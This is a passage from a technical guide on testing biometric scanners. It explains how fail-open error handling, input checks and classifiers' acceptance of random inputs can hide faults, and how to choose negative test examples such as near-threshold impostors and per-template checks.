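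NIST's 1.5-second limit for extracting features from an image of 640 by 480 pixels applies to the median time because, as Grother and colleagues explain, NIST can't regulate the maximum. Software that meets the limit may therefore still be slow sometimes, so the surrounding system needs its own deadline and a rule for what happens when that deadline passes.

The NIST document requires software to fail closed when its detector finds no face or iris. The software must return an error code and a template, possibly empty, that records the failure. Any later attempt to compare that template with another must return a score of −1 and a second error code.

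This works as long as the surrounding system reads the error codes. Suppose a programmer forgets to check them and uses only the score. For faces, the mistake would be harmless, because a higher score means a closer match and −1 is lower than any valid score. For irises, NIST's scores are distances that start at 0, so a score of −1, which is meant to cause a rejection, would look better than a perfect match. The system would then accept an image in which the detector had found no iris.

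A tester can check for this by disabling or delaying the detector in an isolated copy of the system. The best test input is a cleanly cropped scan of an enrolled person, submitted under that person's name. The classifier would accept such a scan, so a refusal must come from the rule for handling the failure. A stranger's scan would be a poor choice because a working classifier would refuse it even if the system had failed open.

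Logs should show whether the detector found nothing or failed. Aware uses different codes for "no faces found" and for an error during the search. The scanner should reject the input in both cases, but a sudden rise in errors means the detector needs repair.

### How the checks can hide a broken classifier

The next table shows what a tester would see from five combinations of a check and a classifier. The check here includes every step before the classifier, and the enrolled person claims the right name.

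| Input-type check | Classifier | Picture of a cat | Unenrolled iris | Enrolled iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | refused | refused | accepted |
| Works | Accepts everything | refused | **accepted (error)** | accepted |
| Passes everything | Works | usually refused | refused | accepted |
| Passes everything | Accepts everything | **accepted (error)** | **accepted (error)** | accepted |
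| Refuses everything | Accepts everything | refused | refused | **refused (error)** |

Testing an iris scanner with a picture of a cat doesn't show whether its classifier accepts everything, because a working input check rejects the picture before it reaches the classifier. An unenrolled iris passes that check, and then a healthy classifier rejects it while an always-accept classifier lets it through.

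Real checks are imperfect, so a few pictures without an iris will reach the classifier. Suppose the check stops 99% of them and the classifier accepts everything it receives. The scanner would then accept 1% of these pictures, and by the formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ a tester would need 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false accept. A single unenrolled iris that passes the check would expose the same fault. If the check stopped 99.9% of the pictures, the tester would need 2,995, so improving the check makes them even less useful for testing the classifier. Both numbers assume that the pictures are independent, and would be higher for similar pictures, because a check that rejects one picture of a cat will probably reject others.

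A working classifier can also hide a broken check. If the check passes everything, the scanner may still appear to work because its classifier refuses most cats, although networks sometimes give high match scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. In the last row of the table, a detector that refuses everything hides a classifier that always accepts. Staff would report that the door no longer opens, and once a technician repaired the detector, the door would open for everyone.

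A scanner's overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether the input check or the classifier is rejecting invalid inputs. If the scanner accepts 1% of pictures without an iris, the check may be stopping 99% of them before they reach a classifier that accepts everything, or the check may be stopping none and the classifier accepting 1%. The tester needs to know which stage rejected each input.

Kissner advises against hinting to users why an attempt failed, because an attacker could learn from the hints. The screen can therefore show the same message for every refusal while a protected log records the stage and the reason. Without such a log, a tester of a verification system can submit one stored scan twice, first under the person's own name and then under somebody else's. If the system accepts the first submission, the scan has passed the input-type check, so a refusal of the second should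 come from the comparison.

Android applies similar reasoning to tests of presentation attack detection. An artefact counts as a valid test only if the matcher would accept it as the enrolled person with that detection disabled. Otherwise a refusal might have come from the matcher and would not be evidence about the detector. Android also leaves out attempts in which the phone couldn't get enough data to try a match. A tester counting a classifier's refusals should likewise leave out every input that never reached the classifier.

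Each stage therefore needs its own test. The tester can give the detector pictures with and without irises and check its outputs against the correct labels. The classifier can be tested in an isolated copy that receives cropped irises directly. The complete scanner also needs an end-to-end test, because stages that work separately may not work together. In the example of the score of −1, the detector correctly reports that it found nothing and the comparison correctly returns an error. Both would pass their own tests, so the tester would see the door open only when testing the whole system.

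### Enrolling unusable images

Enrolment needs the same input checks as daily use. While a bad scan in daily use affects one attempt, a template made from a bad scan stays in the database and is used in later comparisons.

Research on face networks suggests that unusable templates can cause problems beyond inconvenience to their owners. Such a network represents the features of each image as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, where images of the same person should lie close together and images of different people far apart. Deng and colleagues found that when images of different people are gradually blurred, their points gather in one place rather than staying far apart, as one might expect.

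In one experiment, researchers damaged a tenth of 10,000 face images with blur, low resolution, rotation or coverings, then used software to group all the images by similarity. The damaged images formed a group more than a hundred times larger than any other. A similar group appeared among faces that a detector had found in ordinary photographs, without artificial damage. It included dark, blurred and partly covered faces, so visual resemblance alone didn't explain the grouping. Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, also found that some of the hardest faces in a very low-resolution collection lay close to the unrecognisable group.

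This can cause false accepts because two images that are close to the same point must also be fairly close to each other. Many systems measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between two points, seen from the centre of the sphere, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Suppose unusable images of Anna and Boris each have a similarity of 0.9 to the middle of the unrecognisable group. Each lies about 26 degrees from it, so they are at most 52 degrees apart, and their similarity to each other is at least 0.62. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would match them. If Anna's image were her template, Boris could pass as Anna with a bad enough scan, and in an identification system he wouldn't have to claim her name.

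Poor image quality doesn't always increase false accepts. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with computer-generated faces, found that false matches mostly became rarer as images got worse, although low contrast or excessive brightness could produce many. Deng and colleagues' finding matters most when both images are unusable, because spoiled images move away from clear ones and closer to each other. Combinations of defects may also matter more than single ones. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that searches ranked the wrong person above the right one much more often when sunglasses were combined with blur or low resolution.

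Deng and colleagues used the group itself to detect unusable images. They scored each image as

e = 1 − ⟨f_UI, f⟩,

where f is the image's point on the sphere, f_UI is the middle of the unrecognisable group, and the brackets stand for the cosine similarity between them. An image in the middle of the group scores 0. If either image in a comparison scored below 0.60, the system could answer "unsure" instead of "same" or "different". In one benchmark the researchers treated every "unsure" as a refusal. With the false accept rate held at 1 in 100,000, the system made 58% fewer false rejects than before, probably because removing false matches between unusable images allowed a more lenient threshold for the rest. The researchers suggest applying the same limit to stored images when nobody can guarantee that these are recognisable.

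Iris systems can have a similar problem because the comparison skips any part of the iris that the mask marks as hidden. If the masks of two scans leave only a few positions to compare, those positions may agree by chance. If they leave none, software that only counts differences would find zero and report a perfect match. Requiring a minimum usable iris area, a measure defined in the iris quality standard, would keep such scans out of the database.

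Checking only at enrolment may not be enough. ISO/IEC note that images taken for recognition sometimes become reference images later, so a poor scan could enter the database after a good enrolment. In many systems, the quality check also runs on a server after the person has left, and a replacement scan may take days to arrange. The system should not activate the template in the meantime.

To test enrolment, a tester can try to register blank, blurred and covered images and check that the system creates no usable template from them. For an existing database, the tester can run image-quality software on the original images if the operator has kept them. If only templates remain, the tester can compare a small set of unusable images with every template, which may reveal templates that wrongly match them.

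## Why classifiers accept inputs unlike their training data

If an image without an iris gets past the input-type check, the classifier usually, but not always, rejects it. A classifier returns an answer for every possible input, including kinds absent from its training data. The false accept rate doesn't cover those answers, because laboratories measure it with real scans of other people. An untampered classifier can therefore have a low false accept rate and still accept a large share of meaningless inputs.

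### The acceptance region

Zhao and colleagues studied this problem in systems that give each enrolled person their own classifier. They assume that software has scaled each of the n features to lie between 0 and 1, so every possible list of features is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, written [0, 1]ⁿ. For a classifier f that outputs +1 for accept and −1 for reject, the acceptance region is the set of all points that it accepts:

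A_f = {x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : f(x) = +1}.

The cube has a volume of 1, so the volume of the acceptance region is the fraction of the cube that the classifier accepts. This fraction is also the probability that the classifier accepts a random vector, a list of n numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

An example with one feature shows how this volume can differ from the false accept rate. Suppose all of Anna's samples have a value below 0.5 and everyone else's have a value above it. A classifier that accepts values below 0.5 makes no mistakes on anyone's samples, so both its error rates are zero. But it also accepts half of all random numbers between 0 and 1, so an attacker who could submit them would need two attempts on average to be accepted.

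Adding features doesn't necessarily shrink the acceptance region. If only the first of 512 features separates Anna from other people, a classifier may ignore the other 511, in which case its acceptance region is still half of the cube. Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with a perceptron, a simple classifier that divides the cube with a flat boundary.

### Why training leaves the region large

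Real samples fill almost none of the cube. If a person's samples span 65% of the range of each of 512 features, the box that contains them has a volume of 0.65⁵¹², or about 10⁻⁹⁶. Zhao and colleagues measured such boxes for a set of face images and found an average volume of 5.8 × 10⁻⁹⁸ for the enrolled person's samples and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for other people's. A classifier that accepted only points inside the enrolled person's box would almost never accept a random vector.

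Training doesn't produce such a tight boundary because it only reduces errors on the training examples, and a wrong answer in a part of the cube without examples doesn't add to the training error. The researchers divided the range of one facial feature into 100 equal intervals and found that 24 contained no samples from the enrolled person or anyone else. The boundary can move within such a gap without changing the training error. With hundreds of features, nearly the whole cube contains no examples, so how much of it the classifier accepts depends on how the learning algorithm happens to extend the boundary.

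The size of the acceptance region also depends on how much the samples vary. Zhao and colleagues simulated 50 people with 50 features each and made one person's samples increasingly variable. With all four types of classifier tested, that person's acceptance region grew to fill nearly the whole cube, while the person's false accept and false reject rates rose only slightly. The averages for all 50 people barely changed, so a system-wide report would not have shown the problem. Making everyone else's samples more variable shrank the person's acceptance region, because the negative examples then covered more of the cube.

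### Random vectors against trained classifiers

To find out whether the problem occurs with real data, the researchers rebuilt four kinds of biometric system from public collections:

- gait, with 30 people and 562 features from motion sensors
- touch, with 35 people and 27 features from swipes on a phone screen
- face, with 100 people and 512 features
- voice, with 118 people and 1,024 features

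The researchers trained four types of classifier for each person. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with a flat boundary, and a radial SVM can use a curved one. The random forest took a vote among 100 decision trees, and the fourth type was a deep neural network. Each classifier trained on 70% of the samples, with equal numbers from the enrolled person and from everyone else. The researchers used the remaining 30% to find the equal error rate, then submitted one million random vectors to each classifier at the threshold that gave this rate.

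In 9 of the 16 combinations, the average share of random vectors accepted was higher than the equal error rate. The largest gap was in face recognition, where the random forest had an equal error rate of 3% but accepted 78% of random vectors. The neural network accepted only 10%, but a buyer comparing equal error rates would have chosen the random forest, because the neural network's rate was 9.5%.

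Acceptance rates also varied widely between people. The random forest for voices accepted only 1% of random vectors on average, but one person's classifier accepted nearly all of them, despite an equal error rate of about 0.1. Testers therefore have to measure the acceptance region for each enrolled person.

Raising the threshold reduced the problem for random forests but made little difference for many of the other classifiers. Zhao and colleagues show in their conference slides that, for faces, a higher threshold reduced the forest's acceptance of random vectors to zero but hardly changed the linear SVM's. They suggest that the trees in a forest give different outputs in regions without data because each tree trains on a different subset of the data.

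To see how that could produce a figure as high as 0.78, suppose each of 100 trees accepts a random vector with probability 0.55, independently of the others. A majority then accepts it about 82% of the time, but 70 or more trees do so only about 0.2% of the time. Majority voting turns a slight bias toward acceptance in each tree into a strong one in the forest. A stricter threshold removes that bias but causes more false rejects.

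### Random images

A random vector can reach the classifier only if something bypasses both the camera and feature extraction. In a separate experiment, the researchers therefore generated 100,000 images of 160 by 160 pixels, with a random colour for every pixel, and passed them through FaceNet, the published network that had produced the face features. They skipped face detection, so a complete system with a working input-type check would probably have rejected these images earlier.

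| Face classifier | Equal error rate | Random vectors accepted | Random images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Radial SVM | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The forest accepted most random vectors but few random images, while the radial SVM accepted nine times as many images as vectors. FaceNet maps random images to a small part of the cube. Their features filled a box with a volume of about 4.7 × 10⁻³⁹⁰, which corresponds to about 17% of the range of each feature, and this box overlapped the region of only one enrolled person, by a tiny amount. Deng and colleagues found a similar grouping among unrecognisable faces.

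Because the random images are so close together, one person's classifier may accept nearly all of them and another's nearly none. The linear SVM's average of 0.12 could then mean that about 12 of the 100 people had a classifier that accepted almost any random image. It could also mean that everyone had a moderate risk, which would need a different fix.

To test touch classifiers, the researchers generated 100,000 artificial swipes with realistic lengths and coordinates. The classifiers accepted 18% to 45% of them, but they were already inaccurate, with equal error rates of 21% to 32.5%.

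### Adding noise to the negative examples

Training does not account for regions without data, so the researchers generated artificial feature vectors in those regions for each enrolled person, labelled them as negative examples, and retrained the classifier.

The noise has to lie mostly away from the person's own values, or the classifier would learn to refuse that person. For each feature, the researchers took the person's mean value, μ, and drew noise from a beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. They set these to

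α = |0.5 − μ| + 0.5 and β = 0.5.

They used the number drawn if μ was below 0.5 and subtracted it from 1 otherwise. For a feature with a mean of 0.2, α is 0.8 and the noise averages α/(α + β), or about 0.62, with many values close to 1. For a mean of 0.8, the distribution is mirrored and averages about 0.38. The new training set was one third genuine samples, one third samples from other people, and one third noise.

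The next table gives the results before and after. Each false accept rate is the one at the equal error rate.

| System | Classifier | False accept rate, before | Random vectors accepted, before | False accept rate, after | Random vectors accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | Linear SVM | 0.160 | 0.24 | 0.160 | 0.04 |
| | Radial SVM | 0.140 | 0.18 | 0.140 | 0.04 |
| | Random forest | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
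| | Neural network | 0.215 | 0.20 | 0.170 | 0.00 |
| Touch | Linear SVM | 0.325 | 0.49 | 0.340 | 0.01 |
| | Radial SVM | 0.265 | 0.41 | 0.265 | 0.03 |
| | Random forest | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| | Neural network | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.00 |
| Face | Linear SVM | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.065 | **0.11** |
| | Radial SVM | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| | Random forest | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
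| | Neural network | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.04 |
| Voice | Linear SVM | 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.030 | **0.06** |
| | Radial SVM | 0.020 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.00 |
| | Random forest | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Neural network | 0.115 | 0.08 | 0.090 | 0.02 |

The random forest trained on faces went from accepting 0.78 of random vectors to 0.00, with no change in its false accept rate. The false accept rate rose in three combinations of classifier and biometric, most for the neural network on touch. Random acceptance was below the false accept rate in all but two combinations, which are shown in bold in Zhao and colleagues' table, although their text says it was below in every one. Both exceptions involve the linear SVM, perhaps because a flat boundary can't enclose a person's samples, however much noise surrounds them.

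Beta noise did little to reduce acceptance of random images, because almost none of it falls in the small region where their features lie. With the linear SVM for faces, acceptance of random images rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.14. The researchers therefore added the features of some random images to the training set as negatives. These features, the beta noise, the genuine samples and other people's samples each made up a quarter of the set. Acceptance of random images then fell to 0.00 for the two SVMs and the forest and to 0.03 for the neural network. Acceptance of artificial swipes fell to 0.01 or less. The false accept rate again rose only slightly, from 0.050 to 0.075 for the linear SVM on faces.

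These tests used the same kind of random image as the training, so they don't show whether the retrained classifiers would also reject a blank image or a picture of a cat, whose features may lie in a different region of feature space.

### Matchers that measure distance

A system without a trained classifier can compare a scan with a template by distance, so its acceptance region is a small area around the template. Zhao and colleagues cite an argument by Pagnin and colleagues that the chance of a random input falling in this area shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated data from 50 people, using the average of each person's samples as the template and cosine similarity to compare inputs with it. The matcher accepted almost no random vectors, but it had a higher equal error rate than the trained classifiers.

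Many modern face systems also apply a threshold to the cosine similarity between points on a sphere. For a sphere in 512 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, a point chosen uniformly at random has less than a 1 in 10³³ chance of matching a given template. The higher error rate in the simulation may not carry over to these systems, because their developers train the network specifically to separate people by distance.

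The calculation behind this protection assumes random points, but random images don't produce random points. Meaningless images may gather near a bad template, as unrecognisable faces can. The protection also depends on how the system makes its final comparison. The face forest that accepted 78% of random vectors used features from FaceNet, whose designers meant them to be compared by distance, so good features don't make up for a classifier that accepts too much. Špetlík and Razumenić's iris matcher uses a trained network for the comparison, so we can infer little about it from the result for cosine similarity.

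### Confidence far from the training data

Researchers had described a related problem in general-purpose image classifiers before Zhao's experiments. These classifiers choose among several classes, such as cat, dog and lorry, and report a confidence for each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, in a very common type of network, confidence rises on inputs far from the training data.

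Their proof applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the number of regions is finite, almost any input x multiplied by a growing number t eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes linearly with t, at a different rate for each class, so the gap between the highest score and the next keeps widening. Confidence is usually calculated from these gaps with the softmax formula, so it approaches 100% for one class as t increases.

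The theorem applies only if input values can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a range check would stop the extreme cases, but the effect also occurs within that range. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until four ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the values back into the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of these images.

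They also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, becomes almost equally confident in every class as inputs move far from the training data. Its units respond to the distance between the input and stored training examples, and the response fades as that distance grows. Like the cosine matcher, it has a limit on distance built into its structure.

Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks on batches that were half noise images, teaching them to give all classes equal confidence on the noise. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 8.87%. Zhao and colleagues proposed a similar method for biometrics two years later.

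The size of the improvement depended on the images. Average confidence fell from 80.0% to 32.7% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 76.4% to 76.1% on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 with different classes. It was still 98.5% on noise that the researchers had adjusted to raise confidence. A second method, which searched during training for the image near each noise image that produced the highest confidence, reduced that figure to 11.2% but left confidence on CIFAR-100 at 76.4%. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles the training data.

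### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to add a detector that estimates whether an input is of a kind the network trained on. It overlaps with anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition (the rejection of unknown classes), and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers all four together. Most detectors compute a score from the network's confidence or its internal features and compare it with a threshold.

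Researchers often report the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. This measure, the AUROC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping criticism of these detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that training a network only to tell known classes apart does not train it to distinguish those classes from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then tested it on dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles also occur in dogs, and a standard feature-based detector achieved an AUROC of only 53.7%.

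Detectors that use the network's confidence have a different weakness, because low confidence can also mean that a familiar image is ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested such detectors on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the detectors also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Larger networks did better, but even with the largest one, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't fully separate ImageNet from a closely related set of unfamiliar images.

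Other recent evaluations are less pessimistic, but they also find that results depend heavily on the circumstances. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently, with eight sets of unfamiliar images. No detector was best in every test. The type of unfamiliar image explained about 34% of the variation in results, and the particular pairing of detector and network explained a further 21%. Detection tended to improve with the network's accuracy up to the level reached with standard training, then declined slightly as more elaborate training raised accuracy further. A developer who switches to a more accurate recognition network therefore can't assume that it will be better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based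 on distances or statistics of the features, which were more consistent.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases. One method, which fine-tunes the network to improve its detection score, detected unfamiliar images better than a detector based on plain confidence and did not reduce accuracy on familiar ones. This suggests that detection can work in a narrow field with its own data, and a biometric scanner is also a narrow application.

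### Does training with outliers generalise?

The per-person classifiers in Zhao's experiments have a class for "anyone or anything else". Li and colleagues consider such a class the most natural fix for an ordinary classifier, but found that it works only if its training examples resemble the inputs the system later receives. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, training a biometric classifier on other people's scans teaches it to reject other people, but may do little to help it reject blank images.

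Training with outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on altered versions of familiar inputs. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a varied collection of unfamiliar images. Its detection improved on most test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. But its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A scanner with the same problem would refuse an enrolled person because of unusual lighting, so a developer who adds negatives to the training set should recheck the false reject rate under both good and poor conditions.

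Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the benefit remains when the outliers change. They fitted detectors to the features of trained networks, using several collections of unfamiliar images. They then scored each detector with the usual test, on new images from a collection used to fit it, and with a stricter test, on images from a collection left out of the fitting.

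| Detector | Networks trained on | AUROC, collection seen in fitting | AUROC, collection not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to outliers | CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear detector fitted to outliers | CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| No fitting to outliers | ImageNet | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Linear detector fitted to outliers | ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% |

The detectors fitted to outliers had mostly learned to recognise particular collections of them. On CIFAR-100, fitting appeared to add nearly 14 percentage points, but on a new collection the fitted detector did worse than one that used no outliers. On ImageNet, a small part of the gain remained.

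Lee and Kang derive a formula for this loss. Let Δ be the displacement from the average features of familiar images to those of the new collection, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the collections used for fitting. For a linear detector, the loss in separation, measured in standard deviations, is

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

The detector loses nothing if the new outliers lie in the same direction as the old ones (θ = 0), but it loses all its ability to separate them if they lie at a right angle (cos θ = 0). Choosing a single constant on a collection set aside for that purpose caused no such loss. For larger fits, the loss depended mainly on the detector's input. On ImageNet, detectors with 13 fitted numbers lost about 2 percentage points of AUROC if their input did not indicate which known class an image was close to, and about 11 if it did.

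None of these evaluations used biometric data, but the same test would suit Zhao and colleagues' remedy. They trained and tested on random images, which corresponds to the third column of the table. To fill in the fourth column, a developer could train with random images and other people's scans as negative examples, leave out another kind, such as blank images, and measure how many of those the classifier accepts.

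## Choosing test inputs that must be rejected

An iris scanner should reject a blank image, a stranger's iris and a printed photograph of an enrolled person, each at a different stage. A rejection is evidence only about the stage that made it, so a tester should choose each invalid input to expose a specific fault. The best inputs are wrong in only one respect, so that every stage except the one under test would accept them.

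A live scan of an unenrolled person tests only the iris comparison, because the image has the right format, contains a clear iris and comes from the approved camera. A printed photograph of a stranger doesn't isolate either check, because the scanner could reject it as an artefact or as the wrong person. A photograph of an enrolled person, shown under that person's name, tests only the artefact detector.

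Some inputs, such as a picture of a cat, are unavoidably wrong in several ways. For these, the tester needs the reason code, which is the entry in the protected log that records which stage rejected the input and why. Every product has its own codes, so the ones below are plain-language examples.

| Negative example | Stage that should refuse it | Expected reason code | Faults that an acceptance can expose |
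|---|---|---|---|
| Unenrolled person | comparison | no match | classifier accepts everyone, threshold far too low |
| Enrolled person under another name | comparison | no match | system ignores the claimed name, mixed-up templates |
| Look-alike or relative | comparison | no match | threshold slightly too low, network worse at separating similar people |
| Wrong body part or object | detection | no iris found | detector missing or failing open |
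| Blank or noisy image | detection | no iris found | detector failing open, unusable template in the database |
| Malformed or out-of-range data | format check | invalid data | missing format or range check |
| Badly degraded scan | image quality | poor quality | quality check switched off or too lenient |
| Artefact showing an enrolled person | presentation attack detection | artefact suspected | attack detector switched off or too lenient |
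| Injected recording of an enrolled person | evidence of origin | untrusted source | signature or camera check switched off |

A test fails if the system rejects the input with the wrong code. If a blank image returns "no match", the system refused access, but the image reached the classifier, so the detector that should have stopped it isn't working. Products that merge these stages may return different codes even when they work properly, so the tester can record the codes that the approved system returns and investigate any later change.

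### Strangers, colleagues and relatives

A few unenrolled people are enough to expose an always-accept fault. Testing enrolled people under other names takes more organising but requires no new volunteers. Fifty employees can each claim 49 wrong names, which makes 2,450 combinations. Software can run all of them on stored scans. If someone has mixed up two templates, one of these combinations will produce a match. In an identification system nobody claims a name, so the tester checks that the system doesn't return the wrong one.

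Relatives are more useful as test impostors for some biometrics than for others. Siblings often have similar faces, and many face recognition systems can wrongly accept one identical twin as the other. Identical twins' irises differ about as much as those of unrelated people, so testing an iris scanner with a twin is about the same as testing it with a stranger.

People can also imitate a user's voice, so Android distinguishes the false accept rate, which covers randomly chosen wrong inputs, from an "imposter acceptance rate", which covers people trying to sound like the user. In its voice test, participants of different genders and accents hear the enrolled person speak and then mimic them. For faces and irises, Android does not require a separate imposter measurement and relies on its tests with photographs.

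### Unusable scans and false ones

Pictures of objects should include some that resemble valid inputs. An iris detector that rejects a picture of a cat on a sofa may still accept a close-up of a dog's eye or a dark round button. Blank images should include black, white and grey ones, because software may treat them differently.

Malformed data can expose mistakes in the final decision as well as in the format check. One example is the value "not a number", which software produces when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, checking whether this value is larger or smaller than any number returns false. A program that accepts only if the score is above the threshold will therefore reject it, while a program that rejects only if the score is below the threshold will accept it. The two programs make the same decision for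 every ordinary score that doesn't exactly equal the threshold, so strangers' scans are unlikely to reveal the difference.

Testers should label degraded scans carefully, because a slightly blurred scan of Anna submitted under her own name is still a positive example, and a scanner that accepts it is working well. They should test the quality check with scans of enrolled people that are clearly worse than the operator's stated minimum, and test the classifier in poor conditions with strangers' scans that are just good enough to pass the quality check.

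Artefacts and injected recordings should show an enrolled volunteer, for the reason given above. The injected group should include real recordings, not just deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard* describes research in which Persona, a company that sells injection attack detection, and the University at Buffalo found that attackers inject real people's faces more often than AI-generated ones. A detector that looks for signs of AI generation might pass a test made up only of deepfakes and still miss real recordings.

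### Negatives just below the threshold

Most strangers score far below the threshold, so testing with them exposes large faults but often misses small ones. Suppose a face scanner accepts scores above 0.80. A tester submits five stored faces under Anna's name and has already recorded their scores from the approved system. Someone then lowers the threshold.

| Face submitted as Anna | Recorded score | Score after the change | Decision at 0.80 | Decision at 0.75 | Decision at 0.50 |
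|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly man | 0.05 | 0.05 | reject | reject | reject |
| Older woman | 0.31 | 0.31 | reject | reject | reject |
| Woman of Anna's age | 0.58 | 0.58 | reject | reject | **accept** |
| Cousin | 0.73 | 0.73 | reject | reject | **accept** |
| Sister | 0.78 | 0.78 | reject | **accept** | **accept** |

The scores stay the same because the network hasn't changed. Only the sister's image reveals the drop to 0.75. Testing with a thousand strangers who all scored below 0.60 would not have revealed it. The decisions also show roughly where the threshold now is. If the scanner accepts the three highest-scoring faces and refuses the other two, the threshold must lie between 0.31 and 0.58. No image in this set would reveal a drop from 0.80 to 0.79.

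Testers can also find such images without relying on relatives, by running the approved system on a large collection of non-matching pairs and keeping those it narrowly rejected. Among three million pairs, about as many as Špetlík and Razumenić drew from their iris images, a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would accept about 300, and plenty of others should score just below the threshold. Someone should check the identities in these pairs, because wrongly labelled pairs also tend to score high.

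Each image should score below the threshold by slightly more than harmless rounding differences could change its score. The test also has to use stored images, because live scans of Anna's sister might score 0.74 one day and 0.81 the next.

An approved update to the network changes the scores, so the tester then has to select new near-threshold images. These images also can't be used to estimate the false accept rate, because the tester chose them for their high scores. That estimate requires images of strangers chosen without regard to score. Researchers can also compute inputs for which very small changes in a network's weights change its output.

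### Groups, cameras and lighting

Two people of the same sex, age and ancestry usually look more alike than two people picked at random, so an average over random pairs can hide a high error rate within one group. Suppose a database contains two groups of equal size, and the system makes 0.2 false matches per 10,000 comparisons within group A, 3 within group B, and 0.1 between the groups. Half of all random pairs are mixed, so the average is 0.85 per 10,000. That is within NIST's limit of 1, but the rate within group B is three times the limit.

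NIST applies the limit to each demographic group to prevent this. The groups must cover sex and skin tone where these affect performance, and the system must use one threshold for everybody. A developer whose system fails for group B therefore has to improve the network or raise the threshold for all users, and raising it causes more false rejects in both groups. The FIDO Alliance has offered an optional test of differences between groups since 2024.

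Few operators could measure such rates themselves. The FIDO Alliance calculates that measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 245 test subjects, so measuring it for each of four groups would take 980. An operator can still look for gross faults that affect only some people or devices. Four groups, three camera models and three kinds of lighting make 36 combinations, and testing five strangers once in each would take 180 attempts. If a fault let in half of all strangers in one combination, the five attempts there would have about a 97% chance of detecting it.

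The recording device and conditions matter as much as the people tested. Android warns that voice models tuned in an echo-free room with several microphones behave very differently on a phone with one microphone in a noisy place, and calls for tests on the actual device. It also notes that irises of different colours reflect light differently, so an iris test needs a range of eye colours. The FIDO Alliance has laboratories test a range of permitted configurations, such as different thicknesses of glass over the sensor. FIDO's procedure may also change for a product that uses an ordinary camera by day and an infrared one at night. Such a product needs to be tested with both cameras.

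### One template that accepts many people

An average over all users can hide a single bad template. Suppose a company has enrolled 1,000 people, and one person's template matches 5% of strangers while the other 999 match none. The average false match rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum that NIST allows. But a stranger who claims to be the person with the bad template has a 1 in 20 chance of getting in. Biometrics researchers call a user who is this easy to impersonate a "lamb".

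To find such templates, the tester can compare the same 60 strangers with every template, a total of 60,000 comparisons that software can run on stored scans. The bad template should match about three of the strangers, with a 95% chance of at least one match. The tester should report the highest false match rate for any template alongside the average, and re-enrol the template's owner if a poor scan was the cause.

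Testing with sixty strangers wouldn't reveal a morphed template, which is made from an image that blends two people's faces so that both match it. The system would still reject nearly everyone else, so the tester would need to test the second person or examine the original enrolment photograph. ISO/IEC 20059 (ISO, 2025) sets out how to evaluate a system's resistance to morphing for face, iris and finger images.

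### Synthetic faces and irises

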